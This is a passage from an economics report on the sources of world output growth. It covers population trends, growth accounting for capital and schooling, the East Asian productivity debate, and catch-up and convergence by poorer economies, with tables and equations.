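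Gollin and colleagues estimate that a ten-year delay to the Green Revolution would have lowered income per person in the developing world by 17% in 2010 and added 223 million people, about 4% of its population. Total output would have been about 14% lower. They estimate that without any Green Revolution, income per person would have been 51% lower and population would have grown by 2.3% a year between 1964 and 2010 instead of 1.9%. They consider that scenario unlikely because commercial or national breeders would probably have developed similar crops eventually.

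Better harvests lowered infant and adult mortality, but they lowered births even more, which slowed population growth. With fewer children, a larger share of people were of working age, and this accounts for roughly a fifth of the gain in income per person. Workers also left farming for jobs in which they produced more. The calculations leave out environmental damage and effects on world food prices and trade. Gollin wrote early drafts while on an assessment panel of CGIAR, the research consortium that helped develop many of the varieties, but the comparison with earlier trends gives the results some independent support.

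Together, the two studies show that research affects population growth. Medical research raised population, while crop research slowed its growth and raised income. The medical effect was probably larger. Gollin and colleagues cite a later estimate by Acemoglu, Leopoldo Fergusson and Johnson that medical innovations increased population by 45% between 1940 and 1980 in the countries they studied. That amounts to 0.9 percentage points a year, about as much as world population growth accelerated in Maddison's data, from 0.9% a year in 1913–1950 to 1.9% in 1950–1973. Part of the increase came from public health campaigns that applied existing knowledge, not from new research.

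### Slower population growth since the 1960s

World population growth peaked in 1963 at just over 2% a year and had fallen below 1% by 2020, according to Ortiz-Ospina's *Global population growth peaked six decades ago* (2026). Most of the decline came after the 1980s, when population was still growing by about 1.8% a year. Births per woman have fallen from 3.3 in 1990 to 2.3, according to the United Nations' *WPP2024 Key Messages* (2024).

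Slower population growth explains only a small part of why the doubling time lengthened after 1973. In the World Bank's series, output growth fell by 2.1 percentage points between 1962–1973 and 1973–2000, and slower population growth accounts for 0.4 points of that. Population has mattered more since 2000. Output per person has grown faster than in 1973–2000, but population growth has fallen by another 0.5 points, so total output has grown a little more slowly. If population had kept growing at its 1962–1973 rate while output per person grew as it did, world output would have doubled in 18 or 19 years after 2000 instead of 24.

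Population growth will probably keep falling. StatisticsTimes, using United Nations projections, puts it at 0.83% in 2026 and 0.5% by 2046, and the United Nations (2024) expects population to peak at around 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. The table shows the doubling time at each rate of population growth if output per person keeps growing by 1.7% a year, as it did in 2000–2023. It also shows how fast output per person would have to grow for the economy to double in fifteen years.

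| Population growth | Doubling time | Output per person growth needed to double in fifteen years |
|---|---|---|
| 2.25% (1964) | 18 years | 2.4% a year |
| 0.83% (2026) | 28 years | 3.8% a year |
| 0.5% (2046) | 32 years | 4.1% a year |
| 0% (mid-2080s) | 41 years | 4.6% a year |

These doubling times may be too long if slower population growth raises output per person, as both studies suggest it did in poorer countries. Ageing has the opposite effect on output per person, because growth in the number of workers will slow before population growth does. Manyika and colleagues reported a forecast that world employment would barely grow over the following fifty years. In the World Bank's series, output per person grew by 3.1% a year even in 1962–1973, well below the 3.8% that a fifteen-year doubling now requires.

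## What capital deepening adds

Capital deepening also raises output per person. How much it adds to world growth depends on the period, the data and how economists write the growth-accounting equation.

### Two ways of crediting capital

In standard growth accounting, capital deepening's contribution to growth in output per worker equals capital's share of income multiplied by the growth rate of capital per worker. If that share is one-third, output per worker grows by 2% a year, and the ratio of capital to output stays constant, then capital per worker must also grow by 2% a year. Capital deepening contributes a third of that, or 0.67 percentage points, and total factor productivity contributes the other 1.33.

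Many economists who study long-run growth rearrange the equation. Let *y* be the growth rate of output per worker, *k* that of capital per worker, *a* that of total factor productivity, and *α* capital's share of income. The usual form is *y* = *αk* + *a*. Subtracting *αy* from both sides and dividing by 1 − *α* gives

$$y = \frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\,(k-y) + \frac{a}{1-\alpha}$$

The term *k* − *y*, the growth rate of the ratio of capital to output, is zero in the example. Capital therefore contributes nothing, and productivity contributes the full 2 points (1.33 divided by two-thirds).

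Both results come from the same data, but they answer different questions. The usual form gives the growth that would have occurred if capital per worker had risen as it did but productivity had not changed. The capital–output form takes into account that productivity growth leads to investment. If productivity rises by 1%, output rises by 1%. An economy that invests a constant share of its output then invests 1% more, and its capital stock eventually grows by 1%. That raises output by another third of a percent, which leads to more investment, and so on, for a total increase of 1 + 1/3 + 1/9 + …, or 1.5%. Without productivity growth, capital per worker in this economy would eventually stop rising, and so would output per worker.

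The choice of form matters a great deal for the United States. According to Charles Jones's *The Facts of Economic Growth* (2016), output per hour in American private business grew by 2.5% a year from 1948 to 2013. Jones uses the capital–output form because he wants to credit productivity with the investment it causes. In that form, the rising capital–output ratio contributed 0.1 points, changes in the workforce such as longer schooling 0.3, and productivity 2.0. With a capital share of one-third, the usual form would give capital about 0.9 points and productivity about 1.3.

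Barry Bosworth and Susan Collins, economists at the Brookings Institution, prefer the usual form. They accept that it overstates capital's role if some investment is a response to productivity growth. But the capital–output form assumes that capital adjusts fully and automatically, when investment also depends on taxes and access to finance. They argue in *The Empirics of Growth* (2003) that a constant capital–output ratio is a poor assumption for developing countries, many of which are far from a steady state. They think the ideal measure would lie between the two forms.

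Causation also runs in the other direction, because firms often get new technology by buying new machines. In the United States, the price of equipment relative to other goods has fallen by more than two-thirds since 1960, as Jones notes, while spending on equipment has stayed a steady share of GDP. Firms have therefore bought far more equipment for the same share of GDP. Growth accounting records this as capital deepening, although much of it results from innovation in the industries that make the equipment.

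The form also affects comparisons between countries. Bosworth and Collins measured how much of the variation in growth across 84 countries between 1960 and 2000 each source accounted for. In the usual form, physical capital accounts for 43% of the variation and total factor productivity for 54%. In the capital–output form, the figures are 12% and 83%. Most of the difference comes from how capital's contribution is defined, though some economists have concluded from results like the second pair that investment hardly matters for development.

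The capital–output form attributes more growth to organized research than the other form does. If capital's share is one-third, it multiplies the contribution of any given rate of productivity growth by 1.5.

### Schooling as a form of capital

Schooling resembles investment in machines because people give up earnings while they study and produce more afterwards. Economists call the result human capital. Bosworth and Collins include it by multiplying the number of workers by an index *H*, which depends on the average number of years of schooling, *s*:

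$$Y = A K^{\alpha}(LH)^{1-\alpha}, \qquad H = 1.07^{s}$$

Each extra year of schooling makes a worker count as 7% more labour. If capital's share of income is 0.35, one more year of schooling for the whole workforce raises output by about 4.5% when the capital stock doesn't change.

The 7% comes from wages in rich countries, where people with one more year of schooling earn about that much more on average. The premium is about 10% in Latin America and Asia and 13% in Africa, but Bosworth and Collins use 7% for every country. Wages may overstate the effect of schooling if employers pay graduates more partly because a degree shows they were already able. They may understate it if educated workers also make their colleagues more productive or help firms adopt new methods.

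On these assumptions, schooling added about 0.3 percentage points a year to world growth between 1960 and 2000, as average schooling rose by nearly three years. A 12% return, which Bosworth and Collins also tried in earlier work, would raise schooling's contribution to about 0.5 points and lower productivity's by 0.2 points.

Schooling can't contribute at this rate indefinitely, because people can spend only so much of their lives studying. The Conference Board estimates that improvements in labour quality, a broader measure of workers' skills, added 0.3 percentage points a year to world growth in 2000–2007 and 0.2 in 2024.

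### The world from 1960 to 2000

Bosworth and Collins's accounts cover 84 countries that produced about 95% of world output in the late 1990s, but they leave out most of Eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union. Bosworth and Collins estimated each country's capital stock by adding up past investment and subtracting 5% a year for wear and obsolescence, then averaged the countries using purchasing-power weights. The table gives growth rates in percent a year and contributions to output per worker in percentage points.

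| Period | Output | Output per worker | Total factor productivity | Capital deepening | Schooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960–1970 | 5.1 | 3.5 | 1.9 | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| 1970–1980 | 3.9 | 1.9 | 0.3 | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| 1980–1990 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 1990–2000 | 3.3 | 1.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| 1960–2000 | 4.0 | 2.3 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.3 |

Over the whole period, capital deepening and total factor productivity contributed about equally. When the same data are decomposed using the capital–output ratio, capital contributes about 0.3 points, schooling 0.5 and productivity 1.4.

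World output doubled in about 17 years at the average growth rate for 1960–2000. With everything else the same, doubling would have taken 23 years if capital per worker had stayed constant, or about 19 years if the capital–output ratio had stayed constant. Capital deepening therefore shortened the doubling time by two to six years, where the higher figure includes the effect of investment that productivity growth brought about.

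Growth in output per worker and productivity growth both fell by 1.6 points between the 1960s and the 1970s, while the contribution of capital barely changed. A fall in investment therefore does not explain why the fast growth of the 1960s ended.

Not every change in total factor productivity comes from technology, though. In Latin America it fell by 2.3% a year in the 1980s, during the region's debt crisis. Factories and workers stood idle in the slump, and idle capacity shows up in growth accounting as lower productivity.

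### The world since 2000

The Conference Board's accounts begin in 2000 and separate information technology from other capital. The table shows contributions to world output growth in percentage points a year.

| | 2000–2007 | 2011–2019 | 2024 | 2025 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output growth | 4.1 | 3.3 | 3.2 | 3.0 |
| Labour quantity | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Labour quality | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
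| Information technology capital | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Other capital | 1.8 | 2.1 | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| Total factor productivity | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.6 |

Capital contributed 2.4 percentage points of growth in 2000–2007 and 2.5 in 2011–2019, or 59% and 76% of the total. These figures are higher than Bosworth and Collins's partly because they include all growth in capital, while Bosworth and Collins leave out the growth needed to keep capital per worker constant as the workforce grows.

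Estimating the contribution of capital deepening requires an estimate of labour's share of income. In the Conference Board's figures for 2011–2019, American hours of work grew by 1.6% a year and contributed 1.0 point to growth, which implies a share of about 0.6. The same calculation for India gives about 0.5. If labour's share for the world is one-half, capital deepening contributed about 1.9 points a year in 2000–2007 and 2.0 in 2011–2019. The latter is nearly all of the growth in output per worker in the second period, which was about 2.3% a year.

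Switching to the capital–output form makes less difference in the world figures than in the American ones. The world's capital grew by about 5% a year in 2011–2019 and its output by 3.3%. With the same labour share, the rising capital–output ratio contributed about 1.7 points of that output growth. If the ratio had stayed constant, world output would have grown by 1.6% a year and doubled in 43 years instead of 21.

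That calculation probably overstates what the extra capital achieved. If a government builds an airport that few people use, the spending raises the measured capital stock but adds little to output, so measured productivity falls. Poor investments may therefore explain some of the capital contribution and some of the low productivity growth in 2011–2019. China is the most important case, because capital contributed 6.2 of its 7.1 points of growth in those years.

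The Conference Board's productivity estimates are also low compared with others. For the United States in 2000–2007, they show growth of 0.6% a year, while Jones's figures for private business imply about 1.5% in the usual form. The Conference Board covers the whole economy, including government, where statisticians more or less assume zero productivity growth, but this probably explains only part of the gap.

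The estimates for 2024 and 2025 are weak evidence about the trend. World productivity fell by 1.9% in 2020 and rose by 2.0% in 2021, as businesses closed in the pandemic and then reopened. Bosworth and Collins advise against using growth accounts for short periods, because capital changes slowly and most yearly ups and downs in output end up in the residual.

According to the World Bank's *Global Productivity*, worldwide growth in output per worker was half a percentage point lower in 2013–2018 than in the years just before the 2008 financial crisis, mostly because capital accumulated more slowly. In the Conference Board's accounts, by contrast, capital's contribution to world growth rose slightly and productivity growth fell by 0.7 percentage points.

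The two sources largely agree about rich countries. The World Bank attributes almost all of the slowdown there to weak investment. In the Conference Board's figures for mature economies, capital's contribution fell by 0.6 points and productivity's by only 0.2. The sources disagree about poorer countries, where the World Bank attributes about half of the slowdown to productivity. In the Conference Board's figures for emerging economies, productivity growth fell from 1.4% to 0.1% a year, while capital's contribution rose by 0.3 points. Capital's contribution to world growth held up partly because these economies, which accumulate capital faster, grew as a share of the world economy.

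*Global Productivity* also warns that the split leaves out how investment and productivity affect each other. When productivity grows slowly, firms have less reason to invest, and when they invest less, they adopt new methods more slowly. A slowdown that starts in either one can therefore show up in both.

### The East Asian dispute

Hong Kong, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan are the best-known test of how much growth capital can explain. Output per person in all four grew by roughly 6–7% a year from the mid-1960s to about 1990. Alwyn Young examined their censuses and national accounts and concluded that this growth did not reflect exceptional gains in productivity. Many economists had assumed that growth so fast must have come from such gains, as firms learned to use foreign technology.

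*The Tyranny of Numbers* (Young, 1994) starts with the growth of the workforce. In Singapore, the share of the population in work rose from 27% in 1966 to 51% in 1990, so output per worker grew by 4.0% a year while output per person grew by 6.6%. The share of workers with at least some secondary schooling doubled in Hong Kong and Taiwan, tripled in South Korea and quadrupled in Singapore. Investment as a share of output also rose, except in Hong Kong. In Singapore it went from 11% in 1960 to 47% in 1984.

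In Singapore, growth in capital and labour accounted for all of the growth in output. Output grew by 8.5% a year, capital by 11.5%, and labour, adjusted for education and other characteristics, by 5.7%. Labour's share of income was 0.47, so the two inputs contributed 0.47 × 5.7 + 0.53 × 11.5 = 8.8 percentage points a year. This was slightly more than output grew, so total factor productivity fell by 0.3% a year.

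The other three had higher productivity growth, at 1.6–2.4% a year. Young pointed out that several rich and Latin American countries had matched these rates over equally long periods. Singapore's government supplied much of his data but, he reports, disagreed with all his conclusions.

His results partly depend on the usual form of the accounts. The table uses Young's figures to split the growth of output per unit of education-adjusted labour in both forms. The figures for South Korea and Taiwan exclude farming.

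| Economy | Growth, % a year | Usual form: capital | Usual form: productivity | Capital–output form: capital | Capital–output form: productivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong, 1966–1991 | 4.1 | 1.8 | 2.3 | 0.4 | 3.7 |
| Singapore, 1966–1990 | 2.8 | 3.1 | −0.3 | 3.4 | −0.6 |
| South Korea, 1966–1990 | 4.0 | 2.3 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| Taiwan, 1966–1990 | 4.5 | 2.1 | 2.4 | 1.1 | 3.4 |

In South Korea, capital contributes more than productivity in the usual form but less in the capital–output form. Singapore is the only one of the four where capital contributes more in both forms, because its capital grew much faster than its output.

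Chang-Tai Hsieh, another economist, checked these results with separate evidence on wages and the return on capital. Output is the sum of what workers earn and what the owners of capital earn. If *w* is the real wage and *r* the real cost of using a unit of capital for a year, growth accounting therefore also implies

$$g_A = s_L\,g_w + s_K\,g_r$$

Total factor productivity growth can be estimated as the average growth of wages and returns to capital, weighted by their shares of income. Economists call this the dual estimate, and they call the usual one, which uses quantities of output and inputs, the primal estimate. The two should be equal if the data are right.

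If capital's share of income in Singapore was constant and capital grew 3 percentage points a year faster than output, the return on each unit of capital must have halved between 1966 and 1990. Hsieh (2002), in *What Explains the Industrial Revolution in East Asia?*, found instead that the return had stayed constant. His dual estimate of productivity growth exceeded the primal one by more than two points a year in Singapore and by one point in Taiwan, while the two were similar in South Korea and Hong Kong. He concluded that financial controls, taxes on capital income, changes in risk and public investment subsidies could not explain the gap in Singapore.

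In *Alternative Estimates of Productivity Growth in the NICs* (1998), Young had already replied to an early version of Hsieh's paper. He argued that Hsieh had made errors in calculation and method, and that correcting them brought the dual estimates close to the primal ones. He also rejected Hsieh's criticisms of Singapore's investment figures.

In *Growth Accounting with Misallocation*, Fernald and Neiman (2011) proposed an explanation that fits both sets of data. They divided Singapore's firms into a favoured group, which received cheap capital and tax breaks, and the rest. Young had counted all income not paid to workers as a return on capital, so his measure included pure profits, the income a firm earns beyond the full cost of its labour and capital. Those profits shrank relative to the capital stock, which made the return on capital seem to fall faster than it did. Hsieh's measures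 of the cost of capital covered only the other firms, so they missed the growing subsidies to the favoured group.

After correcting for both problems, Fernald and Neiman found that technology in Singapore had declined slightly, a result close to Young's estimate. The favoured firms increased output by nearly 10% a year for two decades while their technology got worse, and the other firms grew by about 6% a year while theirs improved. The data needed for each group do not exist, so Fernald and Neiman combined partial sources, and their estimates depend on how they did so. Their explanation also doesn't produce a large gap for Taiwan, where the dual estimate was higher too.

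*Singapore's Productivity Puzzle*, a later study on the trade ministry's website, applied Hsieh's method to 1997–2009. Its dual estimates were again higher than the primal ones, and the gap was much larger than in Hong Kong. Most of the growth in the dual estimates came from the return on capital, while real wages grew slowly.

Other work on the region mostly supports Young. Crafts (1999), in *East Asian Growth Before and After the Crisis*, reviewed the evidence and found that capital and labour grew unusually fast, while productivity growth was somewhat disappointing. Park and Lau (2015) list several studies that reach a similar conclusion, including their own, but only for the years before 1986. Bosworth and Collins estimate that output per worker in seven East Asian economies, excluding China, grew by 3.9% a year between 1960 and 2000. Physical capital contributed 2.3 percentage points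 of this, more than twice the world average, and productivity contributed 1.0, about the same as elsewhere.

The dispute has little effect on the world total, because these seven economies had a weight of only 5% in Bosworth and Collins's accounts. Adding a point to their productivity growth would raise the world's by 0.05 points. China matters more, and Bosworth and Collins estimated that productivity contributed 5.1 points of the 8.8% yearly growth in its output per worker in the 1990s, and capital deepening 3.2. They used a capital share of 0.35 for every country. With a share of one-half, capital's contribution would rise to about 4.6 points and productivity's would fall to about 3.8.

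## What catch-up by poorer economies adds

Catch-up adds to world growth in proportion to the size of the economies doing it. Japan's extra growth in the 1960s and China's in the 1990s raised world growth, and China's contribution increased as its economy grew. Countries that grow more slowly than the frontier lower world growth, also in proportion to their size.

Growth in world output per person has three parts:

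$$g_{Y/N} = g_F + \sum_i s_i\,(g_i - g_F) + \Big(\sum_i s_i\,n_i - n\Big)$$

Here $g_F$ is growth in income per person at the frontier, represented by the United States. For country *i*, $g_i$ is growth in income per person, $n_i$ is population growth and $s_i$ is the share of world output, while *n* is the growth of world population. The middle term is catch-up, and the last is the composition effect, the change in average world income caused by changes in rich and poor countries' shares of world population.

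### The composition effect

In a simple example, a rich country has an income of 40 per person and a constant population of 1. A poor country has an income of 4 per person and a population of 4 that grows by 2% a year. Together they produce 56, or 11.2 per person. Income per person rises by 2% a year in both countries.

After a year, the rich country produces 40.8 and the poor one 16.6. The total of 57.4, divided among 5.08 people, is 11.3 per person, about 1% more than before. World income per person grows half as fast as income per person in either country because all the additional people live in the poor country, where income per person is about a third of the world average.

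This effect doesn't lower anyone's income. The new people add to output, but by less than a simple split between population and output per person implies. In the example, world population grows by 1.6% a year, while the new people raise world output by only 0.6% a year.

### If every country had grown at the American rate

The three parts can be separated by asking how fast the world economy would have grown if each country's population had grown as it did but its income per person had grown at the American rate. Maddison's tables of output and population allow a rough version of this calculation, with eleven countries and regions each treated as a single economy. In his figures, American income per person grew by 2.4% a year in 1950–1973 and 1.8% in 1973–2001, measured in logarithms.

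The table shows how much faster or slower than the United States each region grew, in percentage points a year. It also shows how much the difference raised or lowered world output by the end of the period, compared with the counterfactual.

| Region | Growth gap, 1950–1973 | Effect on world output in 1973 | Growth gap, 1973–2001 | Effect on world output in 2001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Western Europe | +1.6 | +9.3% | 0.0 | +0.1% |
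| Japan | +5.3 | +6.6% | +0.3 | +0.5% |
| China | +0.4 | +0.5% | +3.3 | +7.6% |
| India | −1.0 | −1.0% | +1.1 | +1.5% |
| Rest of Asia | +1.1 | +2.3% | +0.5 | +1.9% |
| Eastern Europe and the Soviet Union | +1.0 | +3.2% | −2.3 | −5.2% |
| Latin America | +0.1 | +0.3% | −0.9 | −2.5% |
| Africa | −0.4 | −0.4% | −1.6 | −2.0% |
| All followers | | +21% | | +2% |

Western Europe and Japan account for about three-quarters of the catch-up gain in 1950–1973. By 1973 both had reached just over two-thirds of American income per person, up from 48% in 1950 for Western Europe and 20% for Japan. Even in this boom, the period that best fits the fifteen-year figure, catch-up shortened the doubling time of world output by only about three years, from 17.5 to 14.5. Rapid American growth and rapid population growth account for most of the remaining growth in world output.

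This source of growth then ran out. Western Europe's income has stayed at around 75% of the American level since about 1980, according to Jones, who uses a different set of price comparisons. Japan's peaked at 85% in 1995 and then fell to about 75%.

After 1973 the gains came from Asia, where China, India, Japan and the other economies together raised world output in 2001 by about 11%. But the Soviet collapse and slow growth in Latin America and Africa lowered it by nearly 10%. The net gain was less than 0.1 percentage points of annual growth, which shortened the doubling time from 23.6 to 23.0 years.

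That small net figure could easily be slightly negative. If Chinese output grew two percentage points a year more slowly than Maddison estimated, or if American growth followed Jones's series (about 2.0% a year in 1973–2001), catch-up added nothing. African data could raise the figure. Jones reports that Alwyn Young used surveys of household goods such as radios and bicycles to estimate that living standards in sub-Saharan Africa had risen by around 3.5% a year over two decades, much faster than national accounts suggest.

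### How much the composition effect offset

Population grew much faster in poorer countries than in rich ones. Macroscan's *A Long View of Global GDP Growth* (2008), which reprints Maddison's shares, shows developed countries falling from 19% of world population in 1950 to 12% in 1998. If relative incomes had stayed at 1950 levels, this shift would have lowered growth in average world income by about 0.5 percentage points a year. That calculation uses only three groups of countries, and Macroscan appears to count Japan as a developing country, so the eleven-region version is more reliable.

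The composition effect is larger at market exchange rates, because they widen the measured income gap between rich and poor countries. Going by the weights implied by the IMF's growth averages for 2008–2017, the ratio of emerging and developing economies' output to rich countries' output is about 2.7 times smaller at market rates than at purchasing power parity. The lower half of the table applies this factor to every region except Western Europe, North America, Australia, New Zealand and Japan. All figures are in percentage points a year.

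| Weights and period | American growth | Catch-up | Composition effect | World output per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchasing power, 1950–1973 | 2.42 | +0.83 | −0.37 | 2.88 |
| Purchasing power, 1973–2001 | 1.84 | +0.07 | −0.51 | 1.40 |
| Purchasing power, 1950–2001 | 2.10 | +0.35 | −0.39 | 2.06 |
| Market rates, 1950–1973 | 2.42 | +0.97 | −0.56 | 2.83 |
| Market rates, 1973–2001 | 1.84 | +0.05 | −0.71 | 1.18 |
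| Market rates, 1950–2001 | 2.10 | +0.41 | −0.59 | 1.93 |

Between 1950 and 2001, the composition effect offset all of the catch-up gain under both sets of weights. With purchasing-power weights, world income per person grew almost exactly as fast as American income. Poorer countries as a group did gain ground, but the growing share of people living in them cancelled out their gain in the world average. In 1950–1973 alone, the effect offset a little under half of the catch-up gain at purchasing power and a little over half at market rates.

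The market-rate estimates are rough because they use a single factor to represent prices in very different countries. They are still close to the World Bank's series, in which world output per person grew by 1.3% a year in 1973–2000.

The composition effect also changes the earlier split between population and income. On the simple split, population growth contributed 1.9 percentage points to yearly output growth in 1950–1973, but it contributed about 1.5 if each additional person produced their region's average output. For 1973–2001, the figure falls from 1.6 points to 1.1.

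Catch-up has been stronger since 2000. World output per person has grown by about 2.3% a year with purchasing-power weights. By Jones's figures, American output per person grew by 1.7% a year in 2001–2007. Output per hour slowed after that, so 1.7% is a high estimate for the whole period. If the composition effect stayed near −0.4 points, catch-up added about one point a year. Without it, world output would have doubled in about 28 years instead of 20. The composition effect has probably shrunk a little as population growth has slowed, which would lower the catch-up estimate slightly. Slower American growth would raise it.

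At market exchange rates, world output per person grew by 1.7% a year in 2000–2023, about the same as the generous American figure. On this measure, catch-up added about 0.6 points, roughly as much as the composition effect subtracted. Whether catch-up has outweighed the composition effect this century therefore depends partly on the choice of weights.

### More hours of work in low-wage countries

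In *World Productivity* (2020), Mehrdad Esfahani, John Fernald and Bart Hobijn found a similar drag using hours of work instead of population. They combined two editions of a database to cover at least 36 industries in about 40 economies from 1996 to 2014. Those economies together produce around 80% of world output at market exchange rates. The three economists treated each industry in each country as a separate producer, about 1,440 in all.

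World total factor productivity can rise because individual producers improve, or because labour and capital move to places where they produce more. In the version of the paper by Fernald, Esfahani and Hobijn (2022), in *World Productivity*, the labour part of the second effect is

$$\frac{1}{PV}\sum_i (W_i - \bar{W})\,dL_i$$

where *PV* is the value of world output, $W_i$ the hourly cost of labour for producer *i*, $\bar{W}$ the world average and $dL_i$ the change in hours worked. Suppose the world average is $15 an hour. An additional hour in an industry that pays $5 then lowers the sum by $10, and one in an industry that pays $40 raises it by $25. The effect is negative when hours grow mostly in low-wage countries.

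It lowered world productivity growth by 0.39 points a year in 1996–2007 in the older edition of the data, and by 0.51 points in 2001–2014 in the newer one, counting only shifts between countries. These figures are smaller than the composition effect at market rates, as expected, because they are based only on wages, which are part of the income used to calculate the composition effect.

Lower wages may partly reflect less schooling, but when Fernald and colleagues split workers into three skill groups for 1996–2007 to account for this, the drag became larger, because the wage gaps between countries were widest for the most skilled. They also cite studies of migrants whose wages rose two- to fourfold when they moved to the United States, which suggests that much of the gap comes from where people work rather than from their skills.

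Differences in purchasing power account for about a third of the measured drag, because part of the shift was towards industries in China and India that were cheap relative to their productivity.

The average of 0.4 to 0.5 points is a rough guide to the size of the effect, because the data for some of the largest countries are weak. In the older edition, the labour effect, including shifts within countries, was −1.34 points a year in 2001–2004 and +0.50 in 2005–2007, compared with −0.56 and +0.35 in the newer edition. Much of the difference comes from how the two editions construct hours worked in China and India.

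The 2020 version describes the drag as a worsening misallocation of labour. The 2022 version is more cautious, since many people prefer to stay near their families even when they could earn more abroad, and immigration laws stop others from moving. The calculation measures what happened to output, so it does not depend on whether the workers should have moved.

The study also measured how much productivity growth within industries came from each group of countries. The table adds up the study's country figures, in percentage points of yearly world output growth.

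| Period | Advanced, older edition | Emerging, older edition | Advanced, newer edition | Emerging, newer edition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1996–2000 | 0.92 | 0.21 | – | – |
| 2001–2004 | 0.99 | 0.24 | 0.52 | 0.17 |
| 2005–2007 | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| 2008–2010 | – | – | −0.21 | 0.25 |
| 2011–2014 | – | – | 0.11 | 0.07 |

In the older edition, advanced economies' contribution fell by about a third between 2001–2004 and 2005–2007, while emerging economies' contribution more than doubled, keeping the total nearly constant. China provided more than half of the emerging economies' contribution in 2005–2007. The published version, *World Productivity* (Esfahani, Fernald and Hobijn, 2024), dates the end of this offset to 2008, after which world productivity growth fell.

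These figures leave out capital deepening and weight countries at market exchange rates, so they understate catch-up relative to the previous tables. In 2011–2014 emerging economies added almost nothing to world growth through productivity within industries, because declines in Brazil, India and elsewhere cancelled most of China's contribution of 0.28 points.

### Do poor countries grow faster than rich ones?

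Economists have also tested whether poorer countries grow faster on average, a pattern called unconditional convergence. They usually regress each country's growth on its initial income per person, counting every country once, so Togo has the same weight as China. The results measure how widespread catch-up is, but its effect on world output depends mainly on a few large economies.

Jones compares 100 countries over 1960–2011 and finds that poor countries tended to grow neither faster nor slower than rich ones. But among countries that in 1970 belonged to the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, those that were poorer in 1960 grew much faster, and initial income explains 75% of the variation in growth. A common explanation, called conditional convergence, is that countries converge towards different long-run incomes, which depend on their investment, schooling and institutions.

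The pattern changed in the 1990s. Patel, Sandefur and Subramanian (2021), in *The New Era of Unconditional Convergence*, ran the regression on three datasets with every starting year from 1960 to 2010. Poorer countries grew significantly faster than richer ones in all three datasets when the starting year was after 1995, but not when it was earlier. Income per person in the United States was 17 times India's in 1950, almost 30 times in 1990 and 9 times in 2017.

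Most of the change came from faster growth in poorer countries. Average growth rose by a little under one percentage point in low-income countries and by about 1.5 points in middle-income ones. It fell by about half a point in rich countries. The share of low-income countries with negative average growth over the decade fell from 42% in the 1980s to 16% in the 2010s.

Convergence has still been slow. Patel and colleagues estimate that at the pace of 2000–2019, the average developing country would take about 170 years to close half the gap to its long-run income, compared with 35 years at the 2% annual rate of conditional convergence found in earlier studies. By their estimate, a country with one-tenth of another's income grows about 0.9 percentage points a year faster. China's growth has exceeded that of the United States by much more since the 1970s.

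Kremer, Willis and You (2021), in *Converging to Convergence*, found a similar reversal. Incomes diverged by 0.5% a year in 1985–1995 and converged by 0.7% a year in 2005–2015. Policies, schooling and institutions in poorer countries also became more like those in rich ones. Kremer and colleagues accept that the reversal could be temporary, for example because of high commodity prices, but it remains when they leave out resource-rich countries.

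Acemoglu and Molina (2022), in *Comment*, argue that the result appears only because the regressions omit country fixed effects, a separate constant for each country that absorbs its lasting advantages and disadvantages. Kremer and colleagues reply that these constants absorb the differences between rich and poor countries that convergence studies examine. When they let the constants vary by decade, the constants converged. The regressions without fixed effects are more relevant to the growth of world output, because a country that grows faster adds to the total whatever the reason.

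A more recent IMF working paper, *Convergence from Above* (Imam 2026), estimates the income that each country's investment, population and schooling would support, and finds that countries above that level later grow more slowly. On its preferred calculation, close to a third of the convergence measured over 1960–2019 came from richer countries falling back, which narrows income gaps but does not raise world growth. The same caution applies to the counterfactual above, where catch-up also increases if the United States slows down and every other country grows as before.

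China and India account for most of the narrowing of the income gap between countries when countries are weighted by population. Paul and Sumner, writing on a University of Manchester development blog, measure this inequality with a population-weighted Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all countries have the same average income. The coefficient fell from about 0.68 in 1990 to 0.44 in 2015 and has been flat since. Without China and India, it rose from about 0.55 in 1990 to over 0.62 in 2024.

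Catch-up can continue even when the Gini coefficient is flat. China's income per person is now close to the world average, so its further growth does little to reduce inequality between countries, though it still closes the gap with the United States. According to a column on interest.co.nz, China's income per person at purchasing power parity rose from 29.2% of the American level in 2021 to 33.5% in 2026, which means it grew about 2.7 percentage points a year faster than American income. China produces about a fifth of world output by the same measure, so its catch-up alone still adds about half a percentage point to yearly world growth.

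### How new methods spread

Apart from investing heavily, as in East Asia, followers can gain on the frontier by adopting its methods sooner. Suppose a follower uses the frontier's methods with a delay of *L* years, and the frontier's productivity grows at rate *g*. The follower's productivity is then what the frontier's was *L* years earlier, and it grows at

$$g\left(1 - \frac{dL}{dt}\right)$$

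A poorer economy that follows the frontier with a constant delay grows as fast as the frontier and never catches up. If the frontier grows by 2% a year and the delay shortens by six months every year, the poorer economy grows by 3% a year. This extra growth ends once the delay stops shortening.

Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, estimated adoption delays for 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, and the delay was shorter for newer technologies. Differences in adoption accounted for at least a quarter of the differences in income per person between countries.

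With 2% growth at the frontier, a 45-year delay leaves a follower with about 41% of the frontier's income. India's income in 2017 was a ninth of America's, equivalent to a delay of about 110 years. Most of India's gap must therefore come from something other than an average delay in first adoption. A country may have had tractors or telephones for decades while only a small part of its population used them, and it may also have less capital and schooling. By the same measure, China's rise from 29.2% to 33.5% of American income is equivalent to shortening its delay from about 62 years to 55 in five years.

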